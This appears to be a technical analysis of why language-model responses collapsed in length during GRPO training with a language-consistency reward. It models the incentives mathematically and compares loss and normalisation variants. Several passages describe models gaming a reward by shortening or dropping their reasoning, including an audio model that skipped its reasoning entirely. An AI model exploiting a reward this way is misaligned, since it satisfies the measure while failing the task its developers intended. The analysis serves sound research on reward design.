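Ministral had the lowest overall error rate, yet its responses still shortened sharply. In each of the four languages, Qwen3-8B's error rate was between those of two models whose responses shortened. So the error rate doesn't explain why Qwen3-8B was the exception, whichever language Choo and colleagues trained on. The rates on the Bactrian-X prompts could differ, but they would have to be very different to change this.

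Qwen3-8B kept its response length under GRPO, but it lost accuracy under other training methods. DPO lowered its average accuracy by 8.7 points, far more than the other three models lost. Nearly all of this drop came from Japanese, where its accuracy fell from 67.81% to 34.44%. ORPO, which also trains on pairs of responses, reduced its Japanese accuracy to 37.24%.

The length cap may be part of the answer. Qwen3-8B can write long reasoning before it answers, but this can be switched off, as *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) did. Choo and colleagues don't say which mode they used. With reasoning on and TRL's default cap of 256 tokens, many responses would have hit the cap before the model produced an end token. The average length would then have looked flat even if the reward favoured shorter responses. If the reasoning was in English, it also carried no risk of a penalty,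 so cutting it would not have raised the reward.

Another possibility is that Qwen3-8B's confused responses were no longer than its clean ones. *Cliff* (2026) includes a proof that, with a reward for correct answers, GRPO pushes towards longer responses only if the correct ones in a group are longer than the incorrect ones. The same algebra works for any reward with two values. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so if all tokens count equally, the total over a group's tokens is

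$$
\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,|o_i| = c\,\big(\bar L_{\text{clean}}-\bar L_{\text{confused}}\big),
$$

where $\bar L_{\text{clean}}$ and $\bar L_{\text{confused}}$ are the average lengths of the clean and confused responses, and $c$ is the sum of the positive advantages. In a group of eight with one confused response, $c$ is about 2.65. If the clean responses average 200 tokens and the confused one has 300, the total is about −265 and the pressure is towards shorter responses. If the lengths are equal, the total is zero.

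Choo and colleagues don't report the average lengths of clean and confused responses for each model at the start of training, which would be easy to measure. If the gap between the two was large for Llama and Ministral, smaller for Gemma and close to zero for Qwen3-8B, it would account for the whole pattern.

Chance could also explain why Qwen3-8B's responses didn't shorten like the others. The researchers don't say that they repeated any of the runs, and Qwen3-8B's responses might have shortened in a second run with a different random seed.

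### Similar reports from 2026

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Samsung experiment, but two other papers from 2026 describe a collapse in length under GRPO with rewards unrelated to language. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) is about training models not to give in when a user insists on a claim or appeals to authority. Without a length floor, the model drifted into short, hedging replies, and the average response fell below 60 tokens by step 400. The replies in a group then scored almost the same, so GRPO had little to learn from. The researchers stabilised training by first training the model on supervised examples and by using a KL weight of 0.2, five times the default in the older version of TRL.

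The other case is a model that answers questions about audio recordings. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), response length under ordinary GRPO held steady briefly, then fell almost to zero. The researchers think the model learned to earn the reward for its final answer without writing out any reasoning. When they used their own reward, which also scored the reasoning, without its length penalty, responses grew until training became unstable.

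*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that models trained with GRPO often drift into overlong reasoning. Since GRPO doesn't always shorten responses, it is more likely that the reward had a large part in the Samsung result, although the missing settings could still have made the effect stronger.

Experiments with language rewards that also score the content are closer to the Samsung run, but none isolates the cause of its shrinking responses. Dobler and colleagues trained two of the same models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and gave the language reward only when the answer was correct. They report stable training with this design, after early trials in low-resource languages had run into "collapse or overfitting to the format reward". That collapse may not have been a collapse in response length. They also used mathematics and logic problems with checkable answers, whereas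 Bactrian-X consists of general instructions.

*Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) uses a script check much like Samsung's, worth 1 for a consistent response and 0 for a mixed one. It adds this to a score for how close the response is in meaning to a reference answer, weighting meaning at 1.5 and language at 1. A short reply in the right language can still earn the full language score, but it loses on meaning if it leaves out most of the answer. Training Llama-3.1-8B on the Samsung prompts with and without a meaning score, with everything else fixed, would test whether the missing reward for content caused the collapse.

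## Why stopping early raises the language score

A reward that checks only the language of a response doesn't depend on how useful the content is. In the Samsung run, every extra word risked a penalty for being foreign and could earn nothing for being useful. How strongly this favours short responses depends on the form of the reward and on where in a response the errors fall. Choo and colleagues don't work this out, so the formulas and examples that follow are a simplified model, not results from their paper.

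### The chance of a clean response

Suppose each word has the same chance $h$ of being off-language, whatever came before it. (Here $h$ is the risk of an error, not the probability of the end token.) A response of $n$ words is clean only if all $n$ words are, so

$$
P(\text{clean})=(1-h)^n\approx e^{-hn}.
$$

With $h=0.001$, or one foreign word in a thousand, a 300-word response is clean (has no foreign words) about 74% of the time, a 100-word response about 90% and a 10-word response about 99%. If a clean response scores +1 and any other response scores −1, the average rewards are 0.48, 0.81 and 0.98.

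The same reasoning applies partway through a response. A model that has written 100 clean words scores +1 if it stops. If it writes another 200, it still scores at most +1 and has an 18% chance of scoring −1. Stopping is better at every point before the first error, so the best policy under this reward is to stop immediately. Even an empty response would score +1 unless the program had a rule against it.

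The pressure to stop early increases as responses get shorter. Each extra word lowers the average reward by about $2h(1-h)^n$, which is 0.0015 at 300 words and 0.0020 at 10 words.

A model can also raise its reward as the developers intended, by making fewer errors. But the chance of a clean response depends on $hn$, the error rate per word times the number of words, so halving the length raises that chance as much as halving the error rate. A 300-word response with $h=0.0005$ and a 150-word response with $h=0.001$ are both clean about 86% of the time.

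GRPO can pick up this advantage only if the responses in a group differ in length. Suppose half of a model's responses have 100 words, half have 300, and $h$ is 0.001. The clean responses then average 190 words and the confused ones 246, because a long response has more chances to go wrong. When errors are rare, the gap is roughly

$$
\bar L_{\text{confused}}-\bar L_{\text{clean}}\approx\frac{\operatorname{Var}(n)}{\bar n},
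$$

where $\bar n$ is the average length. The gap therefore depends on how much the lengths vary and hardly at all on the error rate, although the error rate still determines how many groups contain a confused response. A length cap that most responses reach would remove both the variation and the gap, which is one way Qwen3-8B could have kept its length.

### How the other rewards depend on length

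A per-token penalty of $\lambda$ lowers the expected reward by $\lambda hn$, so the loss shrinks in proportion to length. When errors are rare, a per-response reward has nearly the same effect, because its expected loss is close to $2hn$. The two differ when errors are common. With $h=0.01$, only 5% of 300-word responses are clean, and cutting them to 250 words raises this to just 8%. The expected per-response reward therefore rises only slightly, whereas the expected per-token penalty falls by the same amount for every word removed.

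A proportion reward does not encourage stopping early while $h$ is constant, because the expected share of target-language words is $1-h$ at any length. Short responses are less likely to contain a foreign word, but each one lowers the reward more, by 0.1 in a 10-word response compared with about 0.003 in a 300-word response.

A reward that requires a minimum share of lines in the right language, such as 95%, varies less regularly with length. Suppose each line has a 3% chance of being in the wrong language. A one-line response passes 97% of the time. A ten-line response passes only if every line is right, which happens 74% of the time. With 20 lines, the rule allows one bad line, and the pass rate rises to 88%. With 100 lines it is 92%, still below the rate for a single line.

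*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* guarded against this when it tested a threshold reward in its Ukrainian experiment. The reward added a bonus of 0.5 if at least half the words were in Ukrainian, but only for responses of more than ten words, to avoid "degenerate short" ones. The final model wrote 85.0% of its words in Ukrainian and solved 62.1% of the problems, about the same as with the proportion reward. The paper reports no run without the length condition, so the result doesn't show whether the model would have learned to give very short responses without it.

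All of this assumes that one foreign word makes the next no more likely. Suppose instead that each word has a 0.1% chance of starting a switch, and that everything after the switch stays in the other language. The chance of a clean response is the same as before. But with $s$ as the chance of a switch, the expected share of target-language words is now

$$
\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(1-s)^k,
$$

which falls as $n$ grows. The table gives the average reward under both assumptions, with $\lambda=0.1$ and each word counted as one token.

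| Reward | Errors | 300 words | 100 words | 10 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-response, +1 or −1 | single words or lasting switch | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Per-token penalty | single words | −0.030 | −0.010 | −0.001 |
| Per-token penalty | lasting switch | −4.10 | −0.49 | −0.005 |
| Proportion | single words | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Proportion | lasting switch | 0.863 | 0.951 | 0.995 |

When language switches last, a proportion reward also favours short responses. The per-token penalty favours them more strongly than it does when switches don't last, because cutting a response from 300 words to 100 reduces the expected loss by a factor of eight instead of three.

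A reward based on the proportion of words in the target language also favours shorter responses if words in the wrong language become more likely later in a response, though the effect can be small. If each of the first 100 words has a 0.1% chance of being in the wrong language and each later word has a 0.3% chance, the expected proportion in the target language is 99.90% for a 100-word response and 99.77% for a 300-word response.

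### Where errors fall in real responses

The published pass rates give a rough test of whether errors are independent. Across the untrained models that Choo and colleagues tested, 99.92% of words and 96.68% of responses were clean. If errors were independent, these figures would imply a typical length of

$$
n=\frac{\ln 0.9668}{\ln 0.9992}\approx 42\text{ words}.
$$

Choo and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning in all these tests, and 42 words is short for that. If the real responses were longer, the foreign words must have clustered in fewer responses than they would by chance.

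The averages pool four models, four languages and five tests, so individual results are a better check. For Llama-3.1-8B on the monolingual Korean prompts, the two rates imply answers of about 100 words, which is plausible. For the same model solving school arithmetic in Korean, they imply 21 words, which is too few for most worked solutions. For Gemma-3-4B on Chinese knowledge questions, they imply fewer than two words. In that case, either more than half the words in the confused responses were foreign or those responses were much longer than the rest.

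Language switches also cluster in reasoning models. Li and colleagues counted an average of 4.39 switches per Chinese problem in DeepSeek-R1's responses. This includes switches in both directions, so the model left Chinese and returned about 2.2 times per problem. If these departures had fallen at random, about 89% of responses would have contained at least one, but only 27.1% mixed languages.

Clustering doesn't remove the incentive to stop early under a per-response reward, because only the first foreign word affects the score. If the risk of that first error is the same at every position, shortening every response to a fraction $q$ of its length raises the pass rate from $p$ to $p^q$. In the Korean tests, 91.0% of Llama's responses were clean. Halving every response would raise this to 95.4%, and cutting each to a tenth of its length would raise it to 99.1%. The average reward would rise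 from 0.82 to 0.91 and 0.98, respectively.

This prediction fails if the model starts in the wrong language. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) tested the older Llama 3 8B on prompts in 15 languages. The model used the right language in every line of 36.5% of responses, and in 39.9% of lines overall. If the responses had similar numbers of lines, only about 5% of the lines in the failed responses were in the right language, so most of those responses must have been in the wrong language, usually English, almost from the beginning. Shortening them would not have put them in the right language.

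In the same experiment, Nie and colleagues replaced the first wrong-language token in each confused response with the token chosen by a multilingually trained version of the model. This raised the share of fully correct responses from 36.5% to 68.9%, so in many responses a single token determined the language of the rest.

Switches in the middle of a response are closer to the stray Ukrainian words in the Samsung example. *OLA* (2026), a study of prompts that mix two languages, describes models that begin in the right language and then switch mid-sentence or mid-paragraph for no clear reason. Some responses to Korean-English prompts contained Chinese or Cyrillic text. Qwen 2.5 did this more than the other models tested. If these responses had ended before the switch, they would have stayed in the right language.

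It is less clear whether the risk rises steadily through a response. Marchisio and colleagues examined 15 Chinese answers from Cohere's Command R model and found nine points where English appeared, in five of the answers. English tended to appear where many next tokens were about equally likely. This suggests that the risk varies from word to word, but is not evidence that it grows with position.

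Li and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages slightly more often per token in its longer responses to Chinese mathematics problems, and wrote a larger share of them in another language. But the longer responses tended to be for harder problems. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, so a difference between easy and hard problems doesn't by itself give the shorter responses in a group a higher score.

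### Why negative rewards don't accumulate

Under the per-response reward that Choo and colleagues used, a longer response has more chances to trigger the single −1. This explains the shortening better than the "accumulation of negative rewards" they blamed, which would require a penalty on each token rather than one per response.

Their phrase does make sense as a description of many responses together. A large sample of long responses will receive more scores of −1 than an equally large sample of short ones, and as long as errors are rare, the number of −1 scores grows almost in proportion to response length.

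The difference between the two rewards matters most after the first error. Under a per-token penalty, a model that has already written a foreign word can still limit the penalty by stopping, especially if it would otherwise continue in the other language. A per-response reward gives the model an incentive to stop only before the first foreign word, because further ones don't lower the reward.

### Replacing the penalty with a bonus

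A developer might hope to prevent the shortening by rewarding clean responses instead of punishing confused ones. Under GRPO this makes no difference if the per-response reward stands alone, because the change only shifts or rescales the scores. If each reward $r_i$ becomes $r_i'=ar_i+b$ with $a>0$, the group's mean becomes $a\bar r+b$ and its standard deviation becomes $as$, so

$$
A_i'=\frac{(ar_i+b)-(a\bar r+b)}{as}=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}=A_i .
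$$

*MO-GRPO* (2025) includes this short proof, and *ViRA* (2026) adds that $a$ and $b$ can differ from one group to the next. *SetGRPO* (2026) reports a numerical check in which rescaling and shifting the rewards of a fixed set of responses in four ways did not systematically change the responses' weights in training. In practice, the scale matters very slightly in programs that add a small constant to the standard deviation.

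The size of the language reward does matter when it is added to another reward. If correctness is worth 1 and the language score is +1 for an answer with no stray words and −1 for an answer with one, a correct answer with a stray word totals 0 and a wrong answer without one totals 1. With language scores of 1 and 0, the two answers tie at 1. With 0.1 and 0, the correct answer scores higher, 1 to 0.1. *MO-GRPO* includes a proof that rescaling one of two conflicting rewards can reverse which answer scores higher. Adding the same constant to both language scores still makes no difference, so 0 and −1 also produce a tie.

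Adding a constant for every token changes the relative scores of responses in a group, because the responses have different lengths. Suppose a developer replaces a penalty of 0.1 for each foreign token with a bonus of 0.1 for each clean one. Two clean responses of 300 and 100 tokens both score 0 under the penalty, but 30 and 10 under the bonus. GRPO then favours the longer response, which rewards padding.

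In principle, a developer could remove the incentive to stop early by adding a small reward $c$ for every token and keeping the penalty $\lambda$ for each foreign one. If a fraction $h$ of tokens are foreign, the average reward per token is $c-\lambda h$, which is zero when $c=\lambda h$. With $\lambda=0.1$ and $h=0.001$, $c$ would be 0.0001. But $h$ differs between prompts and falls as the model improves, so a value of $c$ that was right at the start would later favour longer responses.

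### Ending an episode early

Researchers knew about this effect of per-step rewards well before GRPO. In classical reinforcement learning, an agent such as a simulated robot collects rewards step by step until an episode ends. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) studied agents that learn by imitating an expert. A classifier judges how closely each step resembles the expert's behaviour, and closer matches earn more reward. One common formula makes every reward negative and another makes them all positive, while anything after the episode ends counts as zero. The agent can therefore gain by ending the episode early when rewards are negative and by prolonging it when they are positive.

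The sign of the reward can matter even when the reward contains no information about the task. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the trained classifier with one that gave the same output for every step, which made every reward the same positive number. A simulated hopping robot still reached about a third of the expert's score, because it collected more reward the longer it stayed upright. They also noted that a formula allowing both signs gives mostly negative rewards early in training, when the classifier easily distinguishes the agent's clumsy steps from the expert's. Agents then commonly learn to end the episode instead of imitating the expert. To address this, they had the method learn a value for the state after the episode ends, instead of treating it as zero by default.

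Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, called the two tendencies termination bias and survival bias. They showed that termination bias can help or hurt, depending on how an episode can end. In an empty room where only reaching the goal ended the episode, an agent that received the same negative reward at every step always reached the goal. In another room, opening any of four doors ended the episode, but only the red door counted as success, and the agent went to the nearest door. Jena and colleagues report its success rate as 25% in one part of the paper and 38% in another. Choosing a door at random would succeed 25% of the time.

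Better information reduced the problem. The agent opened the red door 93% of the time when a trained classifier set the size of the negative rewards, and 97% of the time with rewards of both signs. Episodes in that room were shorter with negative rewards than with rewards of both signs, so a falling episode length was not a sign of better performance.

For a language model, the end token is like a door within reach at every step. A per-token penalty is a negative step reward that is zero except at foreign words. The per-response reward of +1 or −1 can be written in the same way, as

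$$
r=1-2\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{a foreign word appears}],
$$

where the last factor is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. In effect, every response starts with +1 and loses 2 at its first foreign word. GRPO removes the initial +1 because every response gets it, and this leaves a negative step reward that can strike only once. Changing the sign of the rewards helps the classical agent because it adds a constant at every step. Changing a penalty into a bonus for the whole response adds the constant only once, so the incentive to stop remains.

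*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the classical warning to language models, arguing that a penalty on every step may lead a model to end its response before it has solved the problem. It presents this as a reason to avoid such penalties, not as an experimental result. A penalty on particular tokens can shorten responses without this harm. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), researchers penalised repeated phrases while training a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had learned to repeat itself on hard questions. Its reasoning got shorter and its test results improved. The model was also rewarded for correct answers, and it would have lost that reward by stopping before it had solved a problem.

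## Which parts of GRPO strengthen the pressure to be short

The incentive to stop early comes from the reward, so any algorithm that raises the average reward can act on it. How strongly it acts depends on how the algorithm turns rewards into updates. In their survey of reinforcement learning for language models, Wang and colleagues write such methods in one common form, in which a coefficient multiplies each token's gradient. Without the clip and the KL penalty, the original GRPO update is

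$$
\nabla J=\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} w_i\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t}),\qquad w_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}\cdot\frac{1}{G\,|o_i|}.
$$

Three features of this coefficient can affect length: the division by the standard deviation $s$, the use of one value for every token in a response, and the division by the response's length $|o_i|$. The KL penalty, which many developers now leave out, can also affect length.

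### Dividing by the standard deviation

Suppose seven of the eight responses in a group are clean and score +1, and the other has a stray word and scores −1. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.66, so the response with the stray word gets an advantage of −2.65 and each clean one gets +0.38. If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, the advantages would be −1.75 and +0.25.

For any reward with two values, the advantages depend only on how many responses get the higher one. If $k$ of $G$ responses are clean, then, as *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* shows,

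$$
A_{\text{clean}}=\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}},\qquad A_{\text{confused}}=-\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}} .
$$

Neither formula includes the size of the penalty, so rescaling a language reward has no effect when it is the only reward.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object that dividing by the standard deviation $s$ gives extra weight to prompts on which almost every response succeeds or almost every one fails. Their variant, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), omits the division. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, makes the stronger claim that very easy and very hard prompts get larger advantages than evenly split ones. That is true of a single failure in a group of eight, which gets an advantage of −2.65, compared with −1 for a failure in an evenly split group, but it is not true of the group as a whole. With rewards of +1 and −1, the average size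 of the advantages in a group is $s$ with the division and $s^2$ without it. For one failure in eight, these are 0.66 and 0.44, and for an even split both are 1. The division therefore makes the lopsided group count 1.5 times as much as it otherwise would, but still less than the even one.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulated the overall effect using 6,000 one-parameter policies, one per prompt, in place of a language model. Their starting success rates came from a real set of mathematics problems. Prompts with success rates below 10% or above 90% contributed 17.0% of the total gradient under GRPO and 14.3% under Dr. GRPO.

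When language is the only reward and errors are rare, the division probably matters even less. If 4% of the responses to every prompt are confused, about 28% of groups of eight contain a confused response, and 86% of those contain exactly one. The division multiplies the advantages in nearly all the useful groups by the same factor of 1.5, and the optimiser largely cancels a constant factor.

That optimiser is usually AdamW, which keeps a running average $m$ of each parameter's gradient and a running average $v$ of the gradient's square. Apart from a term that slowly shrinks the parameters, its step with learning rate $\eta$ is $\eta\,m/(\sqrt v+\epsilon)$. If a developer multiplies every reward by $\phi$ and the gradients grow by the same factor, the step becomes

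$$
\eta\,\frac{\phi m}{\phi\sqrt v+\epsilon}=\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon/\phi},
$$

which is almost the same, because $\epsilon$ is tiny. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for training without a KL penalty. They add that some reinforcement learning programs set $\epsilon$ to $10^{-5}$, a thousand times the usual value, and that this can make the reward's scale matter again when gradients are small.

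Reducing the language penalty has almost no effect under Dr. GRPO either, unless the run also uses a KL penalty. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a smaller reward is weaker relative to the KL term. Hugging Face warns that without this division, the size of the updates depends directly on the raw reward scale. With AdamW, that mostly matters for runs that use a KL penalty.

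All-clean groups carry no signal. Swift's *DAPO*, a documentation page for a training library, describes how DAPO skips groups in which all the rewards are equal and samples new ones until the batch is full. In the 4% example, each batch would contain about 3.6 times as many groups with a confused response. The model would get more information about foreign words from each batch, but also more pressure to be short.

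### When every answer is equally correct

The standard deviation matters much more when the total reward is the sum of a language reward and a correctness reward. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning symbolic music into programs, states that when several rewards are added together and then normalised, the ones that vary most can dominate. Correctness usually varies more than language, but it doesn't vary at all on a prompt where the answers are all right or all wrong.

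Suppose a correct answer earns 0.9 and a response without stray words earns another 0.1. In one group of eight responses, half are correct, and one of the correct ones contains a stray word. In another group of eight, all are correct and one contains a stray word. The table shows how much a wrong answer or a stray word changes a response's advantage.

| Method | Wrong answer, half correct | Stray word, half correct | Stray word, all correct |
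|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.05 | 0.23 | 3.02 |
| No division (Dr. GRPO) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Division by the batch's standard deviation | 2.34 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Separate normalisation (GDPO) | 1.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under GRPO, the penalty for the stray word is 13 times as large when all the answers are correct as it is in the mixed group. It is even larger than the penalty for a wrong answer in the mixed group, though the developer set the language reward at a ninth of the correctness reward. The penalty would be just as large if all eight answers were wrong, so the model would then learn about language and length from eight failed attempts.

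*EFRame* (2025) warns that extra rewards in general, including those for length and format, can have this effect. When the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, GRPO may reward a wrong answer merely for being shorter or punish a correct one for being longer. *EFRame* uses yes-or-no rewards wherever possible.

Leaving out the division by each group's standard deviation removes the magnification. Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch does too, because every group then has the same divisor. Hugging Face offers this as an option in TRL and cites a study that found it more robust. But when all the answers to a prompt are equally correct, the language reward is still the only signal under any of these methods. If a model already solves nearly all its training problems, most of the gradient comes from the language reward, and AdamW scales up the small updates.

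Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose normalising each reward separately and applying the weights afterwards:

$$
A_i=\sum_{k} u_k\,\frac{r_{i,k}-\bar r_k}{s_k}
$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is response $i$'s score on reward $k$, $\bar r_k$ and $s_k$ are the group's mean and standard deviation for that reward, and $u_k$ is its weight. GDPO, developed at NVIDIA, then normalises the totals across the batch. It is mainly designed to preserve distinctions that GRPO loses. For example, with two responses and two yes-or-no rewards, GRPO gives the same advantages whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, while GDPO gives advantages twice as large in the second case.

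GDPO helps with a language reward because the reward's weight still takes effect when all the answers are equally correct. But the weight has to be small. With equal weights, a rare stray word would count for more than a wrong answer, because the confused but correct response in the half-correct group gets $1-2.65=-1.65$, while a clean wrong answer gets $-1+0.38=-0.62$.

Dropping the division can also do harm. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs, the model used the right format 76.33% of the time with GRPO and 80.66% with GDPO. With GRPO minus the division, it never used the right format, although its accuracy was only about one percentage point lower than with standard GRPO. They attribute the failure to unstable training. Another possible reason is that the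 division had been teaching the model the format by magnifying differences in format reward within groups of equally correct answers. A small language reward could lose its effect in the same way.

Lowering a reward's weight may not reduce its influence as much as a developer expects. In a mathematics experiment with DeepSeek-R1-7B, the same team gave one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Cutting the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the limit. They found that a model tends to maximise the easier reward first, whatever its weight. For a model that rarely makes language errors, writing less may be easier than learning which words to avoid.

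### One advantage for every token

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, which *LambdaPO* (2026) calls "a constant credit", so the good text in the confused response gets the same −2.65 as the stray word.

This is less harmful if many responses share the same text. Fontana and colleagues show that the update to a shared opening depends on the weighted sum of the advantages of the responses that contain it. If all eight responses start with the same ten tokens and have equal weight, the sum is $7\times0.38-2.65=0$, so the update doesn't change the probabilities of those tokens. If only the confused response and three clean ones share an opening, the sum is −1.51, and the update makes that opening less likely.

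Sullivan and Koller prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with one score per response is equivalent to a method that scores the intermediate steps, with estimates taken from the sampled responses. GRPO therefore assigns credit more finely than you would expect from a single score, at least where responses overlap. But long free-form answers soon diverge, and after that point the good text in a confused response receives the full penalty. Most of the damage should average out over many groups, because similar text also appears in clean responses, but with eight responses per prompt it adds a good deal of noise.

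The end token gets the same advantage as the rest of the response, and *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* includes a proof that a positive advantage makes stopping more likely. So whenever another response in the group is confused, GRPO reinforces stopping in a clean response, even if that clean response hasn't answered the question yet.

PPO can assign credit more precisely because its second model, the value function $V$, predicts the reward still to come at each point in a response. The usual formula for its advantages is

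$$
A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^{l}\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+V_{t+1}-V_t ,
$$

where $V_t$ is the prediction before token $t$ and $r_t$ is any reward that arrives with the token. The term $\delta_t$ measures how far that token changed the outlook. With $\lambda=0.95$, a common setting, a token ten places before a foreign word shares about 60% of its penalty and one fifty places before shares about 8%. In GRPO, both share all of it. A developer can also give PPO the penalty at the foreign word itself instead of at the end of the response, so that the value function has less to work out.

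Better credit assignment doesn't remove the incentive to stop, though. Take again the model that has written 100 clean words and would normally write 200 more, with a 0.1% risk per word. Its expected score is $2(0.999)^{200}-1\approx0.64$. A perfectly accurate value function gives the following values of $\delta_t$:

| Next step | Expected score afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|
| End the response | 1.00 | +0.36 |
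| Write a clean word | 0.64 | +0.002 |
| Write a foreign word | −1.00 | −1.64 |

PPO correctly assigns nearly all the blame to the foreign word, but it gives ending the response about 220 times as much credit as writing another clean word. GRPO gives the end token and the clean words of a response equal credit. PPO would therefore do less damage to good text than GRPO, but it could teach the model to stop early just as effectively.

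### Weighting by response length

The original GRPO loss divides each response's total by its length, so a token in a short response counts for more than one in a long response. Two widely used variants change this. DAPO divides by the number of tokens in the whole group, and Dr. GRPO divides by a constant $L$, usually the length cap. The coefficients are

$$
\text{original: }\frac{A_i}{G\,|o_i|},\qquad
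\text{DAPO: }\frac{A_i}{\sum_{j}|o_j|},\qquad
\text{Dr. GRPO: }\frac{r_i-\bar r}{G\,L}.
$$

An example group has one clean response of 100 tokens, six clean responses of 200 tokens and one confused response of 300 tokens. The table gives the coefficient for a single token, scaled so that a token in a 200-token clean response has a coefficient of 1.

| Loss | Clean, 100 tokens | Clean, 200 tokens | Confused, 300 tokens |
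|---|---|---|---|
| Original GRPO | 2 | 1 | −4.67 |
| DAPO | 1 | 1 | −7 |
| Dr. GRPO | 1 | 1 | −7 |

DAPO and Dr. GRPO both weight all tokens within a group equally and differ only in how much each group counts relative to others. The original GRPO loss doubles the weight of the short clean response and reduces the penalty on each token of the long confused one.

Liu, Chen and colleagues describe these two effects as a length bias, because the original loss favours short responses among the successful ones and long responses among the failures. They studied models trained on mathematics, where many answers are wrong, and argue that the bias makes wrong answers grow longer. *RL in Name Only* (2025) reports a related result for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model that learned from both correct and incorrect responses wrote longer outputs than one that learned only from correct ones. *Concise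 Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* disputes part of the explanation, because a longer response has more terms to add up as well as a larger divisor. But it also finds that the shorter of two equally good responses usually gets the stronger push on its first token.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Balanced Aggregation* that counting all tokens equally introduces a different bias, by giving more weight to the side with the longer responses. In the example, the confused response is 1.6 times as long as the average clean one, so the negative side of the update gets 1.6 times the weight of the positive side. Their method averages over all the tokens of the positive and negative responses separately, then weights each average by the number of responses on that side.

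A simplified model helps to show what each loss does to length. Suppose the end token has the same probability $e$ at every position, and training can change only that probability. For a response of $n$ tokens, raising the end token's score slightly (its logit, the number the model converts into a probability) raises the log-probability of the whole response in proportion to $1-en$. Weighting this by each loss's coefficients, and using the fact that the advantages sum to zero, gives a total push towards stopping of

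$$
\text{original: }\frac1G\sum_i\frac{A_i}{n_i},\qquad
\text{DAPO: }-\frac{1}{G\,\bar n^{2}}\sum_i A_i\,n_i ,
$$

where $\bar n$ is the group's average length and $e=1/\bar n$. Dr. GRPO always pushes in the same direction as DAPO. The next table applies the model to four groups of eight. It shows the push multiplied by 1,000 and by the group size, and negative numbers mean a push towards longer responses.

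| Clean responses | Confused response | Original | DAPO | Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one of 100 tokens, six of 200 | 300 tokens | 6.3 | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| one of 20 tokens, six of 200 | 300 tokens | 21.4 | 9.2 | 6.4 |
| seven of 200 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10.6 | 23.5 | 10.6 |
| one of 20 tokens, six of 250 | 200 tokens | 14.7 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

In the first three groups, the confused response is longer than the clean ones, and every loss pushes the model towards stopping. The choice of loss matters most when one response is unusually short or long. The original loss is highly sensitive to a very short clean response, so a collapse could speed up once the model starts to produce a few of them. In the last group, the original loss pushes towards shorter responses even though the clean ones are longer on average. DAPO is more sensitive to a very long confused response, which might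 occur when the model switches into another language and doesn't switch back.

Changing the loss therefore may not prevent a length collapse. Balanced Aggregation gives the weakest push towards stopping in the first two groups and ties for the weakest in the third, but it doesn't remove that push.

Zeng and colleagues tested these losses with correctness rewards, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-1.7B on two sets of mathematics problems. On both sets, counting tokens equally gave the larger model a higher peak accuracy than the original weighting but gave the smaller model a lower final accuracy. On the Polaris problems, the smaller model finished at 43.5% with equal tokens, 46.1% with the original weighting and 46.4% with Balanced Aggregation. Balanced Aggregation had the best final accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and problem set. Zeng and colleagues attribute the differences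 to how much response lengths vary and how much they differ between correct and incorrect responses. Both would be easy to record in a run with a language reward.

The weighting may also affect other results less than it affects length. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on only successful responses with training on only failures, and checked whether the length bias explained the difference in performance. The trends were the same with Dr. GRPO's unbiased loss.

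### A weak or missing KL penalty

A KL penalty penalizes a model for ending its responses where the reference model would have continued. Many runs no longer use one. TRL sets the penalty's weight to 0 by default, in which case it doesn't load a reference model. According to Hugging Face, several studies found the term unnecessary, and leaving it out has become common practice. TRL still divides rewards by the group's standard deviation by default, and the *Advanced RL Documentation* for Unsloth, another training library, lists the same default.

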